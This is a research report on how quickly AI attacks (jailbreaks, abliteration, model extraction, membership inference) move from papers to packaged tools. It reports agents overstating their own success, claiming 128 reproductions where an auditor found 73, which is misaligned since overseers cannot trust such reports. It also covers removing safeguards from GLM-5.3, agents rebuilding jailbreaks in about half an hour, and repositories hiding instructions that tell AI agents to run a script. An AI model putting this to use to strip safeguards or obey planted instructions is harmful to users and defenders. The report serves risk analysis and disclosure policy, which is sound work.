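Most of the projects also look tiny. Together they had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each. Stars are a poor measure of use, especially for software people might not want to endorse publicly, but there is little evidence here of how many people used the applications or what harm they did.

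### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, and they don't rise steadily over time. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 in August 2025. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 in another 2025 study, cited by Garcia and colleagues. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 in July 2026.

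| Count | Source | What it includes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Garcia and colleagues | Models whose makers removed the safety training | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 12,182 | Garcia and colleagues | The same models, plus compressed copies and merges | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues | Models thought to lack safeguards, however that came about | Published August 2025 |
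| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | July 2026 |

The figure of 11,598 differs most from the others because it relies on inference. Installing and testing hundreds of thousands of models would have taken too long, so Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models and their training data were related. Starting from 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored, they trained a program to infer the status of the rest. A model was likely to be uncensored if it descended from an uncensored one or was trained on a dataset known to be harmful.

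They checked a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 4 per cent and the inference seems sound. The problem is the definition, which includes base models that never had safety training, as well as copies and merges. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. Those downloads are very weak evidence of demand for models that no longer refuse requests.

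The 10a Labs figure most comparable to Lin and colleagues' total is 12,182, but the two don't cover closely matching sets of models, and their similarity is mostly a coincidence. The 10a Labs figure excludes models from before 2024 and unaltered base models, while Lin and colleagues couldn't include anything made after their study.

Stokel-Walker's figure is lower because it includes only models whose makers tagged them with one of the three words. Some models had also disappeared by the time of that count. An account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues collected their data.

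Of these figures, 3,471 is the best measure of how often people remove safety training. The 12,182 figure is a better measure of how much there is to download, although many of those files contain essentially the same model. Models labelled uncensored also still refuse some unsafe requests. In Sokhansanj's tests, they complied with 74.1 per cent.

### What removal did to GLM-5.3

A short lag would matter less if removing refusals also made a model much less capable. Anthropic researchers tested this on GLM-5.3 and published the results on 29 September 2026, about a month after the model's release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

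Abliteration was one of the techniques. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90 per cent on each of three public tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

| Test | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | About 90% | 3% |
| HarmBench | About 90% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | About 90% | 12% |

Anthropic reported that the change didn't significantly reduce the model's capabilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. That would deter some hobbyists but hardly any criminal groups, and only one person has to pay it because everyone else can then download the result. Running the model is a separate expense. The blogger jyn estimated that even the small Flash version needs $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware, which may be partly why hosted services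 appeal to people.

In one test, models had to write a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because it was so good at writing exploits. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent, Mythos Preview on 6 per cent and GLM-5.3's predecessor on none.

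Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. Wright places the report in an argument between companies that keep their models closed and those, like Nvidia and Meta, that say open-weight models are safer because more people can find the flaws. But others also found the model dangerous. Z.ai said it delayed the release because of the model's hacking ability. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, a US government centre that evaluates AI models rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

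It is harder to say whether the release led to much more harm. Early in October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of the month, after a flood of newly disclosed software flaws and several large hacks, he mostly stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

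The large number of disclosures doesn't settle the question either, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws. None of this evidence isolates the effect of removing the safeguards. If simple jailbreaks worked on the original model more than half the time, some attackers may never have needed a modified copy. A modified copy is more reliable, though, particularly for an agent that has to complete hundreds of steps without a refusal.

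### What hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Sources disagree on whether this covers uncensored models. Lin and colleagues treat uploading one as a breach, and say the platform acts only after users report something. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, because a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for hacking.

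In practice, Hugging Face seems to follow something closer to the narrow reading. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled as being for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 with a less provocative name stayed up on the same account, although the maker says it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other models openly advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. On this evidence, a model's label, which is easy to change, matters at least as much as what the model can do.

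Garcia and colleagues suggest that measures aimed at the repackagers would have more effect, since three accounts make half the copies. This seems right, but the accounts differ. Uncensored models are 80 per cent of the largest account's output but only 6 per cent of the third largest's. The third largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so closing it would mostly remove legitimate work. Someone else could also take over the conversion, because much of it is automated.

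Copies on other sites are a further problem. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. In November 2026, security researchers at Malspark found five Hugging Face repositories with malicious files, most of them labelled uncensored. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one was still available through Ollama that day, with 173 downloads, and that its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file.

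If a file that everyone agrees is malware can outlast a takedown like this, a model that many people want to keep should last much longer. The case also shows a risk to users, since someone who downloads a finished model to avoid the technical work may not have the skill to notice what else is in the file.

Experts disagree about whether platforms should host these models. Weidmann, who calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026). That may be true, but the available data can't confirm it. The 10a Labs study shows what people build and publish, so it misses researchers who test a model without publishing an application on GitHub.

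Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, but he calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. The timing data support him on this point, since people who couldn't make such models themselves got finished ones well before they got Heretic. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and notes that nobody can control a model once it is released.

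Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could adapt a model without removing every safeguard. Some of the legitimate users Weidmann describes might switch to such a model. But the thousands of modified models already online would be unaffected, and someone could remove the new model's safeguards too unless developers can build ones that survive tampering.

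## AI agents that turn papers into working code

People wrote most of the attack tools described so far, and turning a paper into reliable code was often a large part of the work. AI agents can now do much of that part. An agent is a language model that works through a task by running programs, reading the results and correcting its own mistakes. If an agent can build a working attack from a paper in an afternoon, defenders can rely much less on the months that used to pass before a packaged tool appeared.

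### Thirty jailbreaks at half an hour each

The most direct measurement comes from Jailbreak Foundry, a system that Fang and colleagues described in February 2026 and updated in July. Its agents turn jailbreak papers into modules for a shared testing framework. The researchers used it to reproduce 30 attacks, with a mean time of 28.2 minutes and a median of 25.0. Times ranged from three to 96 minutes, and 82 per cent of runs finished within an hour. These times include writing and checking the code, but not the full test of how often each attack succeeds.

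The half hour isn't directly comparable with the weeks or months that Fang and colleagues give for adding an attack by hand, because it counts only working time, while much of the longer wait is probably time when nobody is working on the attack. The 30 attacks come from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. If the February version already covered all of them, they were between 2 and 28 months old when it came out, with a median age of about nine months. Some of the older ones were probably in other frameworks by then. The delay between publication and inclusion in this framework could shrink a lot if someone ran the system on every new paper.

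On average, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, with success rates 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported. Large differences in both directions cancel out in that average. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above, and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. Six attacks got a second attempt after falling well short on the first, and without those second attempts the average difference would have been slightly negative.

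For 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult code that the papers' authors had released, but for the other eight they had only the text. The table shows results separately for these two groups, using the success rates that Fang and colleagues list for each attack.

| What the agents had | Attacks | Mean difference from published success, in points | Attacks more than five points short |
|---|---|---|---|
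| Paper and author code | 22 | +2.0 | 3 |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 | 4 |

Having the original code clearly helped the agents, but they could build working attacks without it. The eight attacks they built from text alone succeeded 86 per cent of the time on average, mostly against GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A 4.5-point shortfall would matter to a researcher comparing defences, but someone who wants an answer to a harmful question could just try again.

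In a separate test, the researchers built five attacks from text alone and again with the code. Average success was 66.5 per cent from text alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, compared with 77.0 per cent in the original papers. The code made a difference of about five points for two of the attacks and nearly 49 for the most complicated one. The researchers didn't pick the five at random. They chose some because they had beaten their published results by the most, so the average benefit of having code may be smaller than 20 points.

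### What the half hour leaves out

Papers were eligible only if they reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two standard test sets. This made the results easy to compare but favoured attacks with a conventional design. The averages cover the 30 attacks that the system reproduced, so they would omit any that it tried and failed to build, just as a naive average of tool lags omits attacks without a tool.

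Shared code, including the framework itself, made up 82.5 per cent of the average module. Someone had to write that code beforehand, as with the first libraries for adversarial examples.

The study covered only text-based attacks that don't need access to a model's internals, which excludes the suffix attack of 2023. Fang and colleagues say that attacks outside the framework's existing structure still require manual engineering. Their results therefore don't show that an agent could package a new extraction attack, or a new way to remove a model's safety training, in half an hour.

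A module in a prepared framework also needs maintenance. Jailbreak Foundry's code is public and documented, but somebody will have to keep it working as models and services change. Most of the attack libraries from before 2023 are now inactive.

Fast integration helps defenders, who can test a model against many recent attacks at once. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 modules on ten models, and the average success rate was 78.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29.5 per cent for the much newer GPT-5.1. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94 per cent of the time. A developer that tested only a few older attacks could easily have missed that weakness.

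### Breaking defences in 2025

A related task had proved much harder for agents a year earlier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave them the paper and code for a defence against adversarial examples and asked for altered images that would defeat it. The agent had to work out which attack would succeed against that defence and adapt it to someone else's code, which involves more than copying a known method.

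*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break 51 real implementations of defences from 46 papers, along with 24 that the makers of a security course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the real implementations. The updated version, published at the ICML machine learning conference in July, had stronger results.

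| Version | Agent | Real defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| March 2025 | Best agent on real defences | 21% | 54% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the tidy exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so a test made only of exercises would not have shown most of the improvement.

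People also struggled with research code. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of manual work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions, the same kinds of problem that later made CleverHans hard to run.

Another result from March 2025 bears more directly on turning papers into tools. For some of the defences, the team gave the agent a paper by other researchers describing an attack, but this didn't significantly improve its success rate.

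Less than a year later, Jailbreak Foundry's agents were routinely building attacks from papers. The comparison is imperfect because text jailbreaks are usually simpler to implement than attacks on image classifiers embedded in research code, but some of the change must come from better models. The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have released several stronger generations of models since Claude Opus 4.

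### Reproducing machine learning papers in general

Attack papers are a small part of machine learning research, and there is more evidence on how well agents reproduce other papers in the field. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests how well agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without seeing the authors' code. The best agent at the time scored 21.0 per cent, and people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored higher on the papers they tried.

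In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores came from a version of the test that grades the code without running it, so they aren't comparable with the earlier score of 21. Qwen's previous model, which scored 64.8 in the same table, is a fairer comparison. Agents have become very good at writing code that contains what a paper describes, but the scores don't show how often that code produces the paper's results.

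Qwen also released the parameters of the model that Qwen3.8-Max is based on. This model is too large for an ordinary computer, but anyone with enough hardware can run it. If a company stopped its own model from implementing attack papers, people with that hardware could still use Qwen's.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Agents had to run the code, and succeeded only if their own experiment produced the published number within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded for 41 per cent of papers whose authors had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate fell to 27 per cent when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 per cent when it had to write the code as well.

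These rates almost certainly understate what the strongest agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and one from Meta, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They also note that recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work. The drop from 41 to 15 per cent is more informative than either rate, because it suggests that having the paper's code still matters a great deal for complicated methods. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent ran the paper's main program.

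Failed runs used an average of 29 per cent of their allotted time on graphics processors, the chips used to train models, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain most of the failures. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Runs cost only about $12 each, or $66 for every confirmed success.

Training can make agents better at replicating research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't seen in training. Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, but it directs other coding agents, which use additional computing power.

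Many people already use agents this way. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, a group called ICML 2026 Agent Repro (2026) invited people to point their coding agents at that year's ICML papers and publish the results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 per cent of them, and the participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 per cent. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. The participants' experiment logs are far from being packaged tools, but they cover more than 2,000 papers in 19 days. Far fewer new attack papers appear in a typical month, so a small group could plausibly try them all.

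Agents will usually have some of the authors' code to consult. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that 87 of 100 randomly chosen papers had released code. But their AI auditor could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight papers. The review by Lent and colleagues suggests that security papers come with usable code less often. An agent that can fill gaps in incomplete code is therefore more useful than one that can only run a finished program.

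### Knowing whether the code works

Agents are often wrong about whether they have succeeded. In the *RECLAIM* study, they claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the auditor, a separate language model, found 73. The weakest agent claimed 43 and the auditor found 10, while the strongest claimed only 19 and the auditor found 27. *RECLAIM* reports that the auditor mostly agreed with human graders.

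In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent matched all 158 of its recorded targets across 12 runs on four scientific papers. But a perfect score didn't always mean the same thing, because repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and differed in how closely they matched the numbers.

AI agents will probably remove the need for expertise sooner for attacks with an obvious sign of success. Someone who asks an agent to build a jailbreak can see whether the target model answers the question, and someone who asks for an adversarial example can see whether the model misclassifies the image. Membership inference is much harder for a non-expert to check, because a result close to chance may just mean that the agent's code is faulty.

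Agents' repairs to old tools also need checking. In one RECLAIM run, the strongest agent rebuilt a failing software package from its source code and got it working on unfamiliar hardware. In another, it replaced a package with a version that it hadn't properly tested, and the auditor rejected the result. Repairs like the first could bring neglected attack libraries back into use, but without checking, a user could end up with an attack that runs but gives wrong results.

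### When nobody needs the packaged tool

Anyone with a suitable framework and a capable agent can now turn a paper on a simple jailbreak into working code with almost no engineering. Methods that involve training models or rebuilding complicated software still take substantial engineering, at least with the cheaper agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested. Commercial safeguards didn't stop Fang and colleagues from using models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write and check their jailbreak modules, although a company might treat a request differently if it looked less like research.

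AI agents make tool lag harder to interpret, because a person can use one to build an attack privately and never publish the code. The attack would still count as right-censored, even if it had become easy to run. If agents make packages less necessary, fewer people may bother to write them, and measured lags could get longer while the attacks become easier to use.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised new attack algorithms, mostly by recombining earlier ones, and its researchers released the resulting code. Because the code existed before the paper, a lag counted from the paper has no meaningful starting point. The lag can be counted from the first public description instead, but only because the researchers published their results, which someone using an agent to invent attacks privately would not do.

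Repeating Fang and colleagues' experiment with each new generation of agents would usefully add to the lag figures. Researchers could give the agents the same set of recent attack papers each time, with and without author code, and record how many attacks they can rebuild and how long it takes. Including extraction, membership inference and attacks that need a model's parameters would show whether the half-hour figure applies to more than text-based jailbreaks. The researchers could publish the times and success rates without releasing the agents' code.

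## What makes the passage from paper to tool fast or slow

The table compares dates for all five kinds of attack. Three kinds have two rows each because attacks within them had very different histories. A question mark means that a date, or a lag calculated from it, is uncertain.

| Attack | First public description | Author code | First packaged tool | First ready-made artefact | Tool lag in months | Artefact lag in months |
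|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples: simple classifiers | 2013 | Same as the tool | AdversariaLib, August 2013 to January 2015 (?) | No date found | 0–24 (?) | Unknown |
| Adversarial examples: deep image networks | December 2013 | No date found | CleverHans, September 2016 | No date found | 33 | Unknown |
| Model extraction | September 2016 | September 2016 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, July 2019 to April 2020 (?) | No date found | 34–43 (?) | Unknown |
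| Membership inference | October 2016 | Released, no date found | mia, September 2018 | None | 23, or 42–45 without mia | Does not apply |
| Jailbreaks: handwritten prompts | December 2022 | None needed | garak, by June 2024 (?) | December 2022 | No more than 18 (?) | 0 |
| Jailbreaks: suffix attack | July 2023 | July 2023 | EasyJailbreak or an earlier package, by March 2024 (?) | July 2023 | No more than 8 (?) | 0 |
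| Safety removal: fine-tuning | Spring 2023 (?) | None needed | None needed | Spring 2023 (?) | Does not apply | 0 |
| Safety removal: abliteration | June 2024 or earlier (?) | No date found | Heretic, November 2025 | 2024 (?) | At least 17 | Probably under 1 (?) |

Each tool lag ends with the first package that could run any attack in that row. The L-BFGS attack itself took longer to be packaged than the 33 months shown for image networks. AdversariaLib, the library by Corona and colleagues, was available by 4 January 2015, when the blogger Patrick Durusau wrote about it, and may have been released more than a year earlier. Membership inference has no artefact lag because its result applies to one record and one model, which leaves little for anyone else to reuse.

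All the datable artefact lags are close to zero, while tool lags range from eight months or less to about three years. The factors that get a finished product into circulation therefore probably differ from those that get an attack into a library.

### Author code

Code released with a paper should speed up packaging, because much of the programming is already done. The suffix attack fits this pattern, as its code came out in July 2023 and a package included the attack within eight months. Model extraction was slower, even though Tramèr and his colleagues released their code in September 2016. The first extraction modules in a well-known library came about three years later and implemented different attacks.

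Far more papers now come with code, so if the release of code by authors determined how quickly attacks were packaged, packaging should have sped up for every kind of attack. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with a statement that their code was open rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to 69 per cent in 2024.

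Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, got a lower figure because they tried to download the code and counted a paper only if its repository contained code to train or test the method. At the four annual conferences in their tables, the combined share rose from 39 per cent in 2021 to 49 per cent in 2024, then slipped to 48 per cent in 2025. The only clear fall in 2025 was at ICCV, a computer vision conference, where the share went from 48 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent. It changed by about two points or less at the other four, although they describe a marked decline at every conference they studied.

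Jailbreak papers may not be following the long-term rise in code release. Among the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 10 of the 12 from 2023 and 2024 had usable author code, compared with 12 of the 18 from 2025. The sample is small and not random, but it shows no increase.

A lot of released code doesn't run. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Sixty per cent came without code, and 56 per cent of the code they could get didn't run after up to an hour of setup and debugging. So about 18 in every 100 papers had code that a stranger could get running within an hour. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that only 20 per cent of the code in that study gave the published results, which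 works out at about eight papers in 100. The sample includes any security paper that trained a model, not only papers about attacks on models, and someone building a tool would presumably try for longer than an hour.

More time doesn't always help. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each defence for AutoAdvExBench and still couldn't reproduce most of them. They noted that this didn't mean the papers were wrong, since in many cases they couldn't recreate the software setup.

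Age only partly explains why research code fails to run. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, looked at 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 on using AI agents to confirm software flaws, and found material online for 59 of them. Of a sample of 18 that Chen ran, ten completed their stated workflow as shipped, and repairing the software setup got only one more to work.

Conference rules seem to have made little difference to code sharing. Coakley and colleagues found that it was already rising before the first conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in code availability after security conferences began setting up committees to check authors' code, although code that passed these checks was more likely to work.

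A helpful author may matter more than a code repository. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe an experiment by Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent overall, and with 85 per cent when the authors helped. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so the help itself may account for only part of that gap. Still, the result is consistent with the history of the adversarial example libraries, which usually added attacks sooner if the attacks' authors were among the developers.

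Author code probably helps most with complicated attacks. When Fang and colleagues compared agents that had the code with agents that had only the paper, the code mainly supplied small details the paper had left out, not the idea of the attack. But the code may not be the reason an attack is packaged quickly. Papers with code get more than twice as many citations on average, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, and a popular attack could attract both careful code and a quick package.

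### Access and computing cost

Handwritten jailbreaks best support the idea that attacks become tools faster when they take few resources to run, because anyone with access to a chatbot could try one for free and share it. At the other extreme, LiRA can require hundreds of comparison models, and the first package known to include it appeared nearly four years after the paper.

Very high resource requirements can hold back an attack's packaging, but low requirements don't seem to be enough to get it packaged quickly. The equation-solving attack on simple models took minutes of queries and still has no known package after ten years. Membership inference on a small classifier needs only queries and modest computing power, yet the first package took 23 months to appear.

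### A common interface

The usual argument for a shared library is that it saves work, and Fang and colleagues measured how much. The original code for the jailbreaks in their study came to 22,714 lines, while the versions rewritten for their framework took 9,549, or 58 per cent fewer. One attack shrank from 2,081 lines to 390, mostly because the framework already handled everything around the attack. A few got longer, including one originally published as a notebook, a document that mixes code and text.

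A garak developer added AutoDAN to the tool only two months after its paper appeared.

An existing library seems to shorten the wait for a packaged attack only if its developers want that attack or somebody else cares enough to add it. Corona and colleagues gave AdversariaLib a simple interface for attacks, put each attack in its own folder and wrote instructions for adding new ones, but in late 2016 the library still contained only their own attack. Similarly, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had both been available for more than a year before the Toolbox included a model extraction attack.

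### Demand and distribution

AdversariaLib may have come too early. *secml* notes that research on these attacks boomed only after the work of Szegedy and colleagues, although others had explored the same kind of attack before. Until then, few people had a reason to use a library or contribute to one.

Demand from outside research has most clearly affected artefacts such as prompts and models. People who wanted a chatbot to answer forbidden questions were sharing prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and hobbyists were publishing uncensored models before the main paper on how to make them came out.

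The same demand didn't produce a tool for abliteration quickly. Heretic arrived at least 17 months after the method became public, though the jump in output that followed shows that many people were ready to use it. The delay was probably because most people just wanted a model that didn't refuse, and they could already download one instead of making it themselves.

Distribution platforms make an existing product easier to find and use, as Ollama did for uncensored models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 110 applications that mentioned Telegram, a messaging service where people can use an uncensored model by chatting with a bot.

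It is harder to show that platforms make packaging faster. Jailbreak prompts spread through ordinary forums for about two months before they had a dedicated site, JailbreakChat. GitHub was available throughout the period in the table, so its availability does not by itself explain why some attacks were packaged faster than others. Hugging Face already hosted many uncensored models before abliteration had a one-command tool.

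### Companies and auditors

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the strongest evidence that company backing helps. It was the first well-known library to include extraction attacks, and it later added membership inference. Its institutional support has also been more secure than that of most tools, because in 2020 IBM transferred it to a foundation for open-source AI projects within the Linux Foundation.

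Even so, extraction is the only attack in the table whose first packaged tool clearly came from a company, and it was one of the slowest to go from paper to tool. The tool mia came from a university lab, and Heretic from one developer.

What counts as company backing isn't always obvious, either. Owotogbe and colleagues class CleverHans as academic, but in July 2017 *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* gave the tool's address as OpenAI's GitHub account. Owotogbe and colleagues also report that companies made about 18 per cent of the 28 tools they cover, which would be five, but their list labels seven as industry projects.

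When an attack also has a respectable use, people have a reason to publish a tool for it openly and companies have a reason to pay for it. For example, several privacy-auditing tools based on membership inference appeared in 2020, as regulators began to take an interest. Adversarial examples have a respectable use too, in testing defences. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) has a section on how to report test results, which helps someone evaluating a defence much more than an attacker.

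Safety removal is a counterexample, since uncensored models spread without anyone having to present them as an audit. Nearly every packaged tool in the table has a respectable purpose, including those that were slow to appear, so having one can't explain much of the difference in speed. A respectable purpose may be nearly essential for a company or university to release a tool, but make little difference to when it does so.

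### AI coding help

The half-hour builds by Fang and colleagues are strong evidence that AI agents can speed up the programming. But agents can't explain most of the table, because nearly all of its first tools came out before agents could do this reliably. Only Heretic is recent enough for agents to have made a large difference, and its release date alone doesn't show whether they did.

AI coding help can make an attack easier to package, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to maintain a tool that few people need. For example, an agent could probably now package the public code for the attack that copies a language model's final layer, but no such package is known.

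Agents run into the same gaps as human programmers. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face told agents participating in *Reproducing ICML 2026* that many AI papers lack code or are hard to reproduce. According to Abid, missing material was one of the main reasons many of their attempts were inconclusive.

### How far the drivers can be ranked

Five kinds of attack are too few to estimate how many months each of eight drivers adds or removes. Splitting the kinds into eight rows helps little, because the drivers tend to occur together. Jailbreaks had strong demand, cheap access and places to share them, and a suitable tool appeared within months, so their speed can't be credited to any one of these.

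The order of the rows also depends on a few judgement calls, such as whether to count mia, which its developers hardly updated. Without it, membership inference ranks as slower to package than model extraction instead of faster.

The factors can still be ranked roughly by how plausibly they explain tool lag. The most convincing is a suitable library whose developers want the attack, particularly if the attack's author is one of them. This explains the timing for AutoDAN and the Boundary Attack, and its absence helps explain the long wait for extraction tools. Code released by the attack's author ranks second because it clearly saves work but often goes unused. Company backing, a respectable use and low cost are weaker candidates. AI coding help could eventually rank near the top for simple attacks, but it is too recent to have affected most of these dates.

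Demand from outside research is the strongest candidate explanation for artefact lag, provided that the product works for people who didn't help make it. Platforms probably affect how widely an artefact spreads more than when it first appears.

### Faster over time, or easier to package?

The table can't show whether lags have shortened for attacks in general or whether newer kinds of attack are easier to package, and both could be true. The suffix attack of 2023 took eight months at most to be packaged, while the attacks of 2013 to 2016 mostly took years, but the suffix attack is also a different kind of attack.

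Comparing attacks published at about the same time helps to isolate the effect of the kind of attack. Three of the attacks came out between August and October 2016:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which produces adversarial examples, reached a package in 12 months.
- Membership inference took 23 months, counting mia.
- Model extraction took 34 to 43 months.

Model extraction took 22 to 31 months longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack to become a packaged tool. The year of publication can't explain the gap, because developers had the same machine learning frameworks to work with for both attacks. Later attacks aren't always packaged faster, either. AutoDAN appeared in October 2023 and took two months, while abliteration appeared by June 2024 and took at least 17. The kind of attack seems to matter a great deal, although part of the difference may come from whether a suitable library already existed.

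Testing whether lags have shortened requires comparing attacks of the same kind from different years. Adversarial examples offer the longest series. The lag was 43 to 51 months for the L-BFGS attack of 2013 and almost nothing for the Boundary Attack of 2017. But the Boundary Attack was added to its authors' own library, and AutoAttack was released as its authors' own package. Without those two, the series ends with the Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016, whose 12-month lag was no shorter than that of the saliency map attack of 2015.

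AdversariaLib makes the trend look even weaker. The researchers who built it were packaging their own 2013 attack, possibly within months. Researchers who build their own tools may have been fast all along, so the apparent speed-up could partly reflect who did the packaging.

A better test would take adversarial example attacks from each year since 2018, exclude those that the libraries' own developers invented, and find the first release of any library that included each one. The lag for each extraction attack in IBM's Toolbox could likewise be measured from that attack's own paper. Finding the earliest packages that contained LiRA and Min-K would improve the membership inference figures, which are currently only upper limits. If lags fell within each group, that would be good evidence that packaging has sped up in general. If they stayed flat, the short lags of recent years would more likely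 be due to the kinds of attack that happened to be new.

Jailbreaks would be the best attacks to study for an effect of AI coding help on packaging speed. Fang and colleagues list 30 of them, with the month of each paper and whether usable author code existed. A researcher could look up when each attack was first included in garak, EasyJailbreak or another framework, then compare 2023 attacks with 2025 attacks, separately for papers with and without code. Some of the 30 have probably never been added to another framework, and the comparison would have to include them as right-censored cases.

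## What the lags imply for disclosure timing

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected vendor about a flaw first and publishing it after an agreed delay. In ordinary software, the delay gives the vendor time to write a patch and customers time to install it before attackers have working code.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this usually works for software. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers also find many software flaws on their own, so keeping a flaw secret for a long time protects people less than it seems to.

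The arrangement works less well when fixes are slow. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. By 22 May 2026, the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some of the reports may have been recent, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

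A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. In *AI Openness*, Saini describes companies that now send fixes to paying or vetted customers before publishing anything. They reason that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours.

### Time to exploit is not tool lag

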